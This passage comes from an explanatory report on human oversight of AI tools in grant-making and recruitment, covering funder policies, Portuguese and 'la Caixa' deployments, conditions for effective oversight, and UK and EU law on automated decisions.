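# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Selections and Grant-Making

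## How AI is used in selections and grant-making

A selection is a process for choosing among applicants for money, a place, a post or an award. Research councils, charitable foundations, universities and employers all run selections, and the steps are much the same in each. Staff check that applications are eligible. An early stage called screening removes some applications before full assessment. Reviewers, who may or may not have the power to decide, then assess the rest, and a panel ranks those applications. A decision-maker, the person or body with the authority to grant or refuse applications, decides the outcome and is accountable for it. Applicants receive notice of the decision, and some appeal.

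AI systems can now do some of the work at each of these steps. Most of the recent ones are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can summarise a document, answer questions about it or write a review of it. Organisations that use AI systems usually say that a person remains in charge, an arrangement known as human oversight. How reliable that assurance is depends on where in the process the AI system is used and what the next person in the process sees.

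### One application from start to finish

Before a public funder judges the merits of a company's proposal, it has to check that the proposal arrived on time, that the company is in the right region and has its taxes in order, and that no mandatory form is missing. An AI system can read the attachments, extract names, dates and amounts, and compare them with what the company entered in the application form. Wagh and Hanna report in *The Future of Grant-Making* that in a trial at MIT Solve, which supports social ventures, a system based on GPT-4 was most reliable at this sort of objective check. A person still has to handle unclear cases, such as a blurred scan or an address that differs by one door number, and any refusal that follows.

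At screening, an AI system may route a proposal to the right panel. It may also label the proposal as unlikely to succeed and suggest dropping it. That label is an AI recommendation, meaning a score, rank, label or suggested verdict that an AI system gives on an application. Reviewers can still turn down a weak proposal that gets through screening, but a false rejection, the removal of an application that full assessment would have advanced or funded, goes unnoticed unless somebody reviews the rejection. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, describes a pilot at the Spanish "la Caixa" Foundation in which human reviewers did this.

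If the company's proposal survives, it needs reviewers. Software can find them by comparing the text of the proposal with what experts have published, and the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) has used machine learning for this. In March 2026, DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, held meetings with over 40 representatives of funders. One funder reported promising results from this kind of matching, and another had piloted AI-drafted biographies of its assessors. A language model can then summarise the proposal for the reviewers, flag contradictions, draft a critique or score the proposal. Scoring takes very little setup. The prompts in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) consist of the criteria, the text of the proposal and a request for a written assessment and a number between 1 and 6.

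A reviewer who already has an AI score for a proposal must decide whether to follow it, as well as judge the proposal. An override is a human decision that departs from the AI recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it, makes overrides less likely.

The next step is to rank the proposals, which is trivial to do by score. A language model can also condense several reviews into one. In *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, the Open University's Knowledge Media Institute announced a project to test AI in that role and three others: triaging weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, and serving as specialist agents that each score one criterion. The panel works mostly on proposals near the funding line, which are hard to tell apart. Technopolis Group cites two studies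 from 2024 in which AI systems agreed with human reviewers about clearly strong and clearly weak cases but struggled with fine differences of merit. Today's models are much better, so the studies need repeating before anyone relies on them to judge what AI can or cannot do.

An AI system can assemble the file and draft the reasons for a decision, which makes it easy for the person responsible to sign quickly. Formal human approval without real consideration of the case is known as rubber-stamping. If a model also writes the notice to the company, a person has to make sure that it gives the panel's actual reasons. On appeal, somebody must be able to reconstruct how the decision was made. Technopolis Group recommends that funders record the tool's purpose and version, the part of the application it analysed, the reviewer responsible, and whether that reviewer accepted, amended or rejected the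 output.

### Informing a decision and determining it

Technopolis Group divides the evaluation of a proposal into three layers. Formal eligibility covers deadlines, documents, location, spending thresholds and other matters that a rule can settle. Interpretative compliance is less clear-cut and covers whether the costs are reasonable, whether the work plan is coherent, and whether the project would have gone ahead without the grant. Substantive merit covers novelty, likely impact and how the proposal compares with its rivals. Merit depends on what the funding programme is trying to achieve, so a funder cannot check it as it would check a date. For example, a proposal of modest scientific interest may suit a regional development fund very well.

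The consultancy would let AI do administrative work in the first layer and act as a non-binding second reader in the interpretative layer. It would limit or prohibit the use of AI for scoring, ranking and exclusion. Across the layers, it mainly distinguishes uses of AI by how close the output comes to deciding. It argues that using AI to inform a reviewer supports the decision, while letting AI determine the outcome delegates the decision to it. Sorting proposals by score therefore carries far more risk than reading a crumpled invoice, even though reading the invoice may be technically harder.

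The distinction between informing a decision and determining it is useful, but where a tool falls depends on how people use it. Eligibility is the most codifiable part of selection, yet an automated check determines the outcome if a failed check closes the file and nobody opens it again. A summary informs a reviewer who also reads the proposal, but it determines which facts can count if the reviewer reads nothing else. Technopolis Group considers such intermediate uses legitimate only if the reviewer can understand, challenge and override the output, and it calls for mandatory human review wherever triage can exclude an applicant. Data protection law also distinguishes between decisions with and without real human involvement.

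The consultancy argues for keeping AI out of merit assessment partly because language-based systems may mistake fluent writing for a good project, tidy paperwork for a capable organisation, and use of the funder's own vocabulary for a real fit with its priorities. Human reviewers make the same mistakes, but the consultancy argues that a machine would make them more uniformly, across every application, and with an air of objectivity. It does not measure this effect.

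### Why funders turn to AI

The immediate reason funders use AI is the growing number of applications. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that, in figures the Research on Research Institute gathered from 12 funders, applications were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022. Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, have grown by more than 80% in seven years, while the number of grants it makes has halved. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 advisory council round and had received more than 35,000 for January 2027. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications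 to Peer Review Practices* (2026) told applicants that most review meetings would discuss only 30–35% of applications, instead of the usual half or so.

Applicants' own use of AI probably accounts for some of this rise, though Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote up the 12-funder analysis, say nobody can yet tell how much. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System*, on the British innovation agency Innovate UK, reports that four in five applicants use generative AI. Applicants can now write a plausible bid with much less work, but the work of assessing each bid has not fallen to match.

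Rees and Wilsdon report that the share of applications below the quality threshold for further consideration fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. A screening tool that removes obviously poor proposals would therefore remove few applications. The crowding is among the good proposals, where Technopolis Group thinks AI judgement is weakest. Rees and Wilsdon nevertheless want funders to use AI to compare applicants' track records and to shortlist, which goes well beyond the uses Technopolis Group accepts.

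Funders have other remedies. Since September 2025, NIH has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, and it refuses to consider applications "substantially developed" by AI (*Apply Responsibly*, 2025). The cap will not reduce the total much, since only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. UKRI wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, and announced eight measures in September 2026. They include limits on demand agreed with universities, rejection by staff before peer review, and wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Another is AI-assisted assessment, which is still being trialled on past applications.

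### Two deployments in Portugal

There are few detailed accounts of AI in a working public funding process. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest. It covers systems the team built with OpenAI's GPT-4o for two Portuguese programmes. The team describes the outputs in both programmes as recommendations only.

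The larger programme reimbursed householders for energy-saving improvements such as new windows, heat pumps and solar panels. It drew about 80,000 applications with about eleven documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for each application. The system extracted details from the invoices and certificates and compared them with the applicant's form. It marked an item as needing no verification if the two agreed and flagged it for the reviewer to check by hand if they differed. Roughly a tenth of the documents were in formats it could not process, and these went to a person with a warning.

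The AI system processed all 80,000 applications in under three weeks. Reviewer productivity rose by only 20.1% because people still did much of the job by hand, but this shortened the whole evaluation by more than two months. In a test on 200 applications, 88% of the system's outputs were accurate, and reviewers could skip manual checking for about 76% of the fields.

The arrangement protects applicants fairly well, because a mismatch leads to human review rather than a refusal. Errors go uncaught when the system passes an item that is wrong, because reviewers have been told not to check the items it passes. Marques and colleagues found such errors to be rare in their test sample. They also report that the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the system came in, and infer that evaluators were making fewer mistakes. That may be right, but this is a before-and-after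 comparison in a programme already under way, and appeals also fall when reviewers gain experience or refuse fewer claims.

The other programme gave grants to small and medium-sized companies for expansion abroad, and it used AI for more than summarising applications of over fifty pages. The AI also looked for inconsistencies, classified the proposed activities, and suggested preliminary scores with reasons. Technopolis Group cites the Portuguese work as evidence for using AI in document handling, but preliminary scoring is one of the evaluative uses it would restrict. One sample analysis in the paper finds "clear added value" because the expected gains exceed the investment, although both figures are about €200,000 and the gain is in turnover, not profit. The developers may have altered the amounts to disguise the company, but a hurried reviewer could still accept this kind of reasoning.

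Marques and colleagues first compared the system's summaries with those that reviewers had written unaided for 50 past applications, and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.77, where 1 is the maximum. In the live call, where reviewers could see the AI text, similarity rose to 0.99 over 11 applications, and measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9. This suggests that reviewers kept the AI text almost word for word, though the developers interpret it as better alignment and more standardised evaluation. The live sample is small, and the summaries may have deserved keeping, but the similarity scores cannot show whether reviewers checked them first.

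Reviewers in the reimbursement programme had mixed reactions to the tool. Those who had helped develop it liked it. Among those introduced to it later, some experienced reviewers estimated time savings of up to 40%, while others could not see how to use it or lost confidence after a few errors, most of them minor.

### What funders allow in late 2026

Most large research funders now let reviewers use AI to tidy the language of their reviews but not to judge proposals. Funders differ in their reasons, in whether they allow AI summaries, and in how their own staff may use AI.

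NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. NIH's reason was confidentiality, as it said nobody can guarantee where the data go or who will see them. It restated the ban in July 2025. The only exception is for accessibility technology, which reviewers must declare in advance. Confidentiality alone would not justify banning a model that ran on a secure machine.

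The European Research Council (ERC) restricts how reviewers use AI even when the model runs on their own computer. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), which the ERC's Scientific Council adopted in March, requires reviewers to protect confidentiality and not to delegate the task of evaluation. Reviewers may therefore not ask even a local model for a summary to save time, since understanding the whole proposal is part of their job. They also may not have AI draft a review for them to edit, or ask it whether their review has missed anything important. Once they have formed a view, they may have a secure, local tool turn their own bullet points into paragraphs, provided that it adds no new judgement.

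UKRI has a similar policy. Its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets assessors use generative AI only to refine language. They must not enter any part of an application into a tool or use one to understand, summarise or evaluate it. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) now has a similar rule, but its earlier policy was stricter. NHMRC (2023) told reviewers to put nothing from an application into an AI system. Since 28 April 2026, it has let them use AI to improve the wording of their comments, but they must rely on their own expertise to evaluate and score. Wesselingh and Roessner (2026) announced this rule jointly for the NHMRC and the Australian Research Council in *Statement from the CEOs of ARC and NHMRC*. Swiss policy is looser. The SNSF's *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews*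 allows reviewers to use AI to help evaluate proposals if they protect confidential data and do not let it replace their own judgement.

Funders often allow themselves wider use of AI than these rules allow reviewers. In the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, UKRI, Wellcome, Cancer Research UK and other British funders say that they may process applications with data-protected AI tools but do not use generative AI to make funding decisions. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* specifies that staff may use such tools to check eligibility or remit, but not to assess quality or aid a decision. According to Technopolis Group, the Research Council of Finland prohibits staff and decision-makers, as well as reviewers, from entering application material into generative AI. The council runs its own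 machine-learning tools for analysis, but says that they neither review applications nor make funding decisions.

ARPA-H, a US agency for high-risk health research, has gone furthest of these funders in live use of AI. For its Intelligent Generator of Research (IGoR) programme, it is piloting secure language models that "organize, summarize, and surface key information" from the short summaries applicants submit first. *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* cites the expected number of submissions, efficiency and consistency, and the chance for government to learn how to use AI at scale. Human experts still do all the evaluation and make all the decisions. ARPA-H has announced the same pilot for a second programme, ADVOCATE. The ERC prohibits its reviewers from using AI in this way. After the first submission, ARPA-H encourages or discourages a full proposal, and it strongly recommends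 that only encouraged applicants submit one. Discouragement is not formally a rejection, though many applicants will presumably treat it as one. The agency's statement does not specify whether its experts must read each submission in full as well as the AI summary.

These rules are hard to enforce. Funders at the DORA meetings said that they rely largely on trust that people will follow the guidelines, and that AI features in ordinary office software make it hard to define what counts as using AI. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has opened an inquiry into allegations that outside experts relied on AI when assessing bids for EU money, according to Digital Watch's *European ombudsman opens probe into AI use in EU funding reviews*. The concerns arose after a Polish company failed to win support from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator programme.

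## What counts as a human decision

Organisations that use AI in selections often promise a "human at the core" or a "human in the loop", or describe the software as decision support. These phrases have no fixed legal meaning. A funder might use them because its staff chose the criteria the AI system applies, a manager can see the scores on a dashboard, an officer clicks a button before each rejection goes out, or somebody read the application and made up their own mind. Only a person who looks at the application itself is likely to notice that the system has misjudged it.

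For applicants, the promise of a "human at the core" matters only if it holds for every application, including rejected ones. It then means that, before each decision took effect, a person considered the application, knew enough to disagree with the AI recommendation, and could have changed the outcome. An auditor can check this from what the reviewer saw, when the applicant received the decision, and how often reviewers have overridden the system.

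### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. They argue that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. In a selection, the most obvious risk to applicants is a false rejection. A person can reliably prevent one only if they can change the outcome (causal power), know that something is wrong and what to do about it (epistemic access), can carry out what they decide (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

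Suppose a foundation's AI system flags weak proposals for rejection, sends each one to a reviewer for confirmation, and wrongly flags a good proposal. The reviewer lacks causal power if the system emails the rejection before she opens the file. She reads the proposal closely, sees the mistake and wants to correct it, but her comments go into a log that nobody uses. Sterz and colleagues call choices like hers pseudo-options because they only seem to influence the result. She doesn't need much power. For an AI tool that makes recommendations to a university admissions committee, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough for a person to be able to overwrite or disregard the output and report problems to the supplier.

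Another reviewer can reinstate any proposal with one click, but he sees only the score and a one-paragraph AI summary. The summary omits a pilot study that answers the system's main objection. He is alert and fair-minded, but he confirms the rejection because nothing he sees suggests that it is wrong. He lacks epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. Reviewers need to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what would happen if they stepped in, though they do not need perfect knowledge. Sterz and colleagues add that understanding the system's input can matter as much as understanding its output.

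Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through. A reviewer might read a full proposal and decide to reinstate it, but then, exhausted after ten hours of work, confirm a batch of rejections that still includes it. She had the knowledge, the authority and the right motives, but didn't follow through on her decision. Boredom is probably a more common problem than exhaustion. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that may be so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Reading hundreds of correctly flagged proposals in a row could have the same effect. A bored reviewer also stops taking in the facts, so losing self-control often means losing epistemic access as well.

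A reviewer may also be able to correct the mistake but not want to. For example, he may see that the proposal is good but let the rejection stand because the proposal comes from a rival laboratory. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of people of colour. Intentions can also go wrong without malice. They describe a hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the tool, but can correct it only by inviting people who appear less suitable. They also suggest that people who have to file a report after each override may leave a bad output alone if they doubt they can justify changing it.

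On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The reviewer whose comments went into a log that no one used is not responsible for the rejection, even if her name is on it. People seem to judge their own responsibility in a similar way. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

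The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues did not test whether people who meet them catch more errors. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough in a given setting, so a funder cannot use the conditions as a pass mark. It can use them to work out why a review step is failing, which helps because a remedy for one failure may not fix another. Training, for example, will not help a reviewer who sees the file after the applicant has received the decision email. Intentions are especially hard to fix by design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions from doing the job badly, but argues that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

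### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

UK data protection law defines automated decisions but not human ones. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament introduced this wording through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had long advised that a token gesture or rubber stamp did not count (ICO, *Meaningful human involvement*). The same test now applies to the police and other law-enforcement bodies, under a provision that came fully into force on 5 February 2026 (*Automated individual decision-making* (2018) gives the amended text).

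Article 22A also defines a significant decision as one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C lists the safeguards that an organisation owes people when it makes significant automated decisions about them, including human review on request. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. A British employer may therefore let software reject candidates by itself if it has a lawful basis and applies the safeguards, but it may not avoid the safeguards by claiming human involvement that did not happen.

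The ICO's detailed interpretation is still a draft. The regulator published it on 31 March 2026 and, according to ICO (2026), consulted on it until 29 May. The ICO's *Technology*, a timetable of guidance in development, gives winter 2026 for the final version, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September, with the same functions.

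The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists draft criteria for human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). A person should review the decision while the review can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and other factors behind the decision. The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects the person to apply it every time they make a decision about somebody. It also expects the organisation to record how the person was involved.

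These criteria cover causal power and epistemic access well, but they cover self-control much less and don't explicitly address intentions. A trained reviewer with full authority and access to the whole file could seem to meet them while too tired to read it, although the ICO also says involvement must be active.

A decision counts as human only if a person is involved before the organisation applies it and while that person can still change it. An appeal therefore does not make an automated rejection a human decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls a review on request "human intervention" and distinguishes it from "human involvement", which happens while the decision is being made. A funder that automatically rejects proposals and promises to reconsider any of them on request offers a safeguard, but its original decisions remain automated.

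Spot checks do not satisfy the test either, because some decisions go unchecked. The test is stricter than the approach of Sterz and colleagues, who count a tool that picks out the cases needing human attention as a possible aid to oversight. In hiring, for example, software might identify applicants whom the AI system has obviously treated fairly, so that a person can concentrate on the rest. That could be a sensible way to supervise the system as a whole, but under the ICO's draft, an applicant whom the software cleared and nobody looked at has had a solely automated decision. Similarly, a funder can estimate how often its process errs by fully and independently assessing a random sample of cases, but this does not add human involvement to the decisions outside the sample.

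#### Why designing the tool does not count

A recruiter may decide how much weight a selection tool gives to adaptability or resourcefulness, and psychologists may help to configure the model. The ICO does not count any of this as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any real decisions about people. A psychologist who sets the weights in January knows nothing about the candidate who applies in June and cannot change that candidate's result. Entering a candidate's data for the system to process does not count either.

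This is consistent with the ICO's treatment of simple rules. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and software turns away the others, the ICO regards the decision as the business's own, since the software only applies a rule. A grant deadline works the same way, because once the funder has set it, the system needs no judgement to identify a late submission. Resourcefulness is different because even after the designer sets the weights, the system still has to judge how resourceful each candidate is.

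Many eligibility checks fall between these examples. "Applicants must have received their doctorate after 2020" is a fixed rule, but a language model applying it has to find the right date in a CV and may mistake the submission date for the award date. The ICO's draft does not settle this kind of case directly. A funder would be safer having a person check any refusal that depends on a model's reading of free text, as the Portuguese reimbursement programme did when the extracted details and the application form disagreed.

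### How one process can produce both kinds of decision

The ICO also spoke to 30 employers about their practices between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The law firm A&O Shearman puts the number at over 30 in *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Most of the employers thought their recruitment tools supported decisions without making them. The tools typically scored each candidate for suitability or "fit", based on application forms or skills tests. Hiring managers then looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates for the next stage by hand. Employers considered this meaningful human involvement.

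The ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

The ICO's main example is a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see the colours and every candidate's answers, and the employer has trained the manager to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, reviews some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore as solely automated decisions. The manager has the authority to advance a red candidate and access to all the relevant information, but uses neither.

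A successful candidate in the same process may have had a human decision, because the manager weighed that person's score, profile and answers. The test applies to each decision, so an employer cannot pass it by describing the process as a whole. Suppose a fellowship programme uses the same three colours, and the tool marks 150 of its 1,000 applicants green, 250 amber and 600 red. An officer carefully reads all the green applications and 100 of the amber ones, then rejects everyone else based on the colour the tool assigned. By the ICO's reasoning, 250 applicants had a human decision and 750 had an automated one. The programme could still truthfully say that a person carefully read every winning application.

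Under the ICO's guidance, employers can either ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about each candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. Its example of meaningful involvement is a recruiter who goes through all the scores, profiles and interview responses, has other information such as CVs to consider, and then decides whether each candidate should progress.

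Reviews can fall anywhere between that recruiter's and that of the manager who glances at the reds. The ICO does not set a minimum time per application, and speed alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. An experienced reviewer may need only a minute to see that a proposal falls outside a programme's remit. An employer needs to know whether the reviewer rejected the application because of its contents or because of the colour beside it, and cannot tell this just from knowing that somebody clicked the button.

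About 30 employers are too few to establish how common the problem is. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely, but the company behind it, Zinc, sells background checks to employers. By contrast, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. That research covered all uses of AI and relied on organisations' own accounts.

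The ICO's impact assessment notes that only 1% of UK businesses reported automated decision-making in 2024, and infers that it is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. But the ICO's recruitment report, from the same month, found that employers who claimed to have human involvement often did not have it in the required sense. The 1% figure therefore probably misses many employers who make automated decisions without realising it.

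### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that the UK is now more permissive because organisations there can also rely on their legitimate interests if they provide safeguards. Wrongly classifying an automated decision as human is therefore riskier in the EU, where the decision may be unlawful even with safeguards.

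In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and passed the results to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court rejected this argument because it would leave a gap in the law. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the woman could not have used it against the agency, and the lender might not know how the score worked.

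The same reasoning could apply to a fellowship programme that buys candidate scores from a software company. If the programme almost always rejects people below a certain score, the company may be making the automated decisions, even though it has never rejected anyone itself and its contract describes the score as advisory. The ruling does not specify how much reliance is too much. A programme that rejects every candidate with a low score is easy to classify, but it is much harder to classify one whose panel reads the files and then follows the score nine times out of ten. The panel may agree with the score because the tool is good, or because automation bias has made its members stop looking for errors. Experiments on how reviewers respond to recommendations offer some evidence about which is more likely.

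Regulators have since taken a similar view of claims that AI only supports a decision. In 2026 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, issued a warning to a company that planned to use an AI tool to analyse, score and rank CVs. The company had said a human would always make the final decision. According to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*, the authority replied that the decision-maker must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the tool's output has not predetermined. The warning was a preventive measure, not a penalty, and the AEPD did not find that the company had broken the law.

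In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced the largest recent penalty under Article 22, a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case concerns dismissing workers rather than selecting them, but it also depended on whether humans were meaningfully involved in the decisions. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the authority found they were not. Human review was possible in principle, but according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority holds that review must be effective and capable of changing the outcome. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that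 there is no final judicial decision yet.

Recruiters can expect more scrutiny of this kind. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, chose the topic of its joint enforcement action for 2027. The topic is recruitment using AI, according to the title of *Actualité du CEPD*, a notice from the French authority, CNIL.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

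The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight separately from data protection law. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

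Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final text of the Act with their four conditions. The powers to reverse an output and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding correspond to epistemic access. They found little on fitting intentions, because the Act regulates what people do, not why they do it. They also criticised Article 14 for mixing very specific measures, such as the stop button, with vague ones, and for singling out automation bias when fatigue, motivation and other biases matter too.

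A stop button is of limited use in a selection. It can halt a screening tool that has started to misread every CV, but it does not restore candidates the tool has already rejected, so the power to reverse an individual output matters more to them.

Article 14 also does not require a person to decide each case. A provider could supply a hiring tool with clear explanations, full access to applications and an easy way to override every score, and an employer could appoint a trained supervisor with authority to override the scores. If the supervisor let the low scores stand without looking at them, the resulting rejections could still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR. An employer therefore cannot rely on its provider's compliance with Article 14 to show that a human made its decisions.

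Selection tools do not yet have to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. In National Law Review's *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance*, the employment lawyers Luís Neto Galvão and Éric Le Quellenec point out that other parts of the Act already apply. For example, it bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer may not use a video interview tool that scores enthusiasm from candidates' faces, even if a person reviews the scores. Separate Omnibus proposals to amend the GDPR are still under negotiation.

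### Which selections these laws cover

A selection can fall under data protection law, the AI Act, both or neither. The table shows which are likely to apply to common types of selection. The entries for fellowships and grants are inferences from the general rules, since neither the ICO's draft guidance nor Annex III mentions them by name.

| Selection | Rules on solely automated decisions (EU and UK GDPR) | High-risk under the EU AI Act |
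|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Apply | Yes |
| University admissions | Apply, if the effect on the applicant is significant | Yes |
| Fellowship for a named person | Probably apply, especially if it pays a salary | Unclear; possibly, if it comes with a post or a place to study |
| Research grant to a university, with a named lead researcher | Unclear; depends on the effect on the researcher | Not listed |
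| Subsidy for a householder | May apply, depending on the effect | Unclear; only if it counts as essential public assistance |
| Grant to a company or charity | Do not protect the organisation | Not listed |

Annex III classifies as high-risk AI systems that target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates or determine admission to educational institutions. It excepts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, or detect patterns without replacing human assessment. A tool that only converts CVs to a standard format could qualify for an exception. The exceptions do not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that scores candidates on their personal qualities would remain high-risk. The Act applies only to AI. As Le Quellenec explains, it covers a tool that learns from past hiring decisions to rank applicants,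 but not a spreadsheet that filters candidates by years of experience.

Grants are harder to classify. The closest entry in Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether individuals are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services. Research funding does not fit that description well. A payment towards a new heat pump might fit better, though it is debatable whether that is essential. A private foundation that uses AI to choose among research projects is probably outside the high-risk category, even if its decisions can make or end a scientist's career.

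Data protection law is broader in one respect, because it applies according to a decision's effect on a person rather than a list of sectors. The ICO tells organisations to consider the effect on someone's finances, employment opportunities and access to education, among other things. A fellowship that pays three years' salary would very likely qualify, while a small travel award might not. The effect can also differ between applicants. Being refused a bridging grant could be a minor setback for a professor with other funding but end a junior researcher's contract. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who will not.

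The main limit is that data protection law protects individuals, not organisations. In the two Portuguese programmes that used GPT-4o, householders applying for energy-saving payments had rights under Article 22 if an automated refusal affected them significantly, but companies applying for export grants did not. Yet the AI system gave preliminary scores only to the companies' applications. A researcher or director named in a company's bid still has rights over their own personal data, but these do not give the company a right to a human decision. The Polish company whose failed bid led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry also lacks this right under data protection law. To object to an assessment by AI, it would have to rely on the funding programme's own rules and the general duties of public bodies.

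## Checking the applications that AI would reject

In the recruitment processes that the ICO examined, managers looked least closely at the candidates whom the software had scored lowest. The "la Caixa" Foundation, one of the biggest charities in southern Europe, instead has two people check any biomedical research proposal that its AI system flags as weak before rejecting it. Proposals without a flag go straight to peer review. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the first two years of this arrangement in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the foundation and its suppliers, but they report mistakes and reviewers' complaints as well as results.

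### The "la Caixa" pilot

At the time of the pilot, the foundation's health research programme received 500 to 700 applications a year and funded about one in twenty. About 200 outside experts scored the proposals from 1 to 8, and around 80 went forward to interviews. The foundation wanted to spare the experts from reading proposals that had almost no chance.

The screening uses three language models that sort text into categories but do not generate it, and that are of a smaller and older type than today's chatbots. The developers trained each model on the full text of proposals from earlier calls and the scores peer reviewers gave them, leaving out personal and institutional data. Each model places a new proposal in one of three classes. In 2023, the bottom class corresponded to scores below 5.54 and the top class to scores above 6.19. The system recommends removing a proposal only if all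 three models independently put it in the bottom class. The models detect statistical similarities between a new proposal and those that did well or badly before, and have no criteria for judging science.

Each flagged proposal then goes to two "eligibility reviewers", who have served on the programme's selection committees. They consider only whether there is reasonable doubt about removing the proposal, and do not score it. If either reviewer has such a doubt, the proposal joins the others in peer review. The foundation tells the reviewers that removing a good proposal by mistake does much more harm than sending a poor one to peer review.

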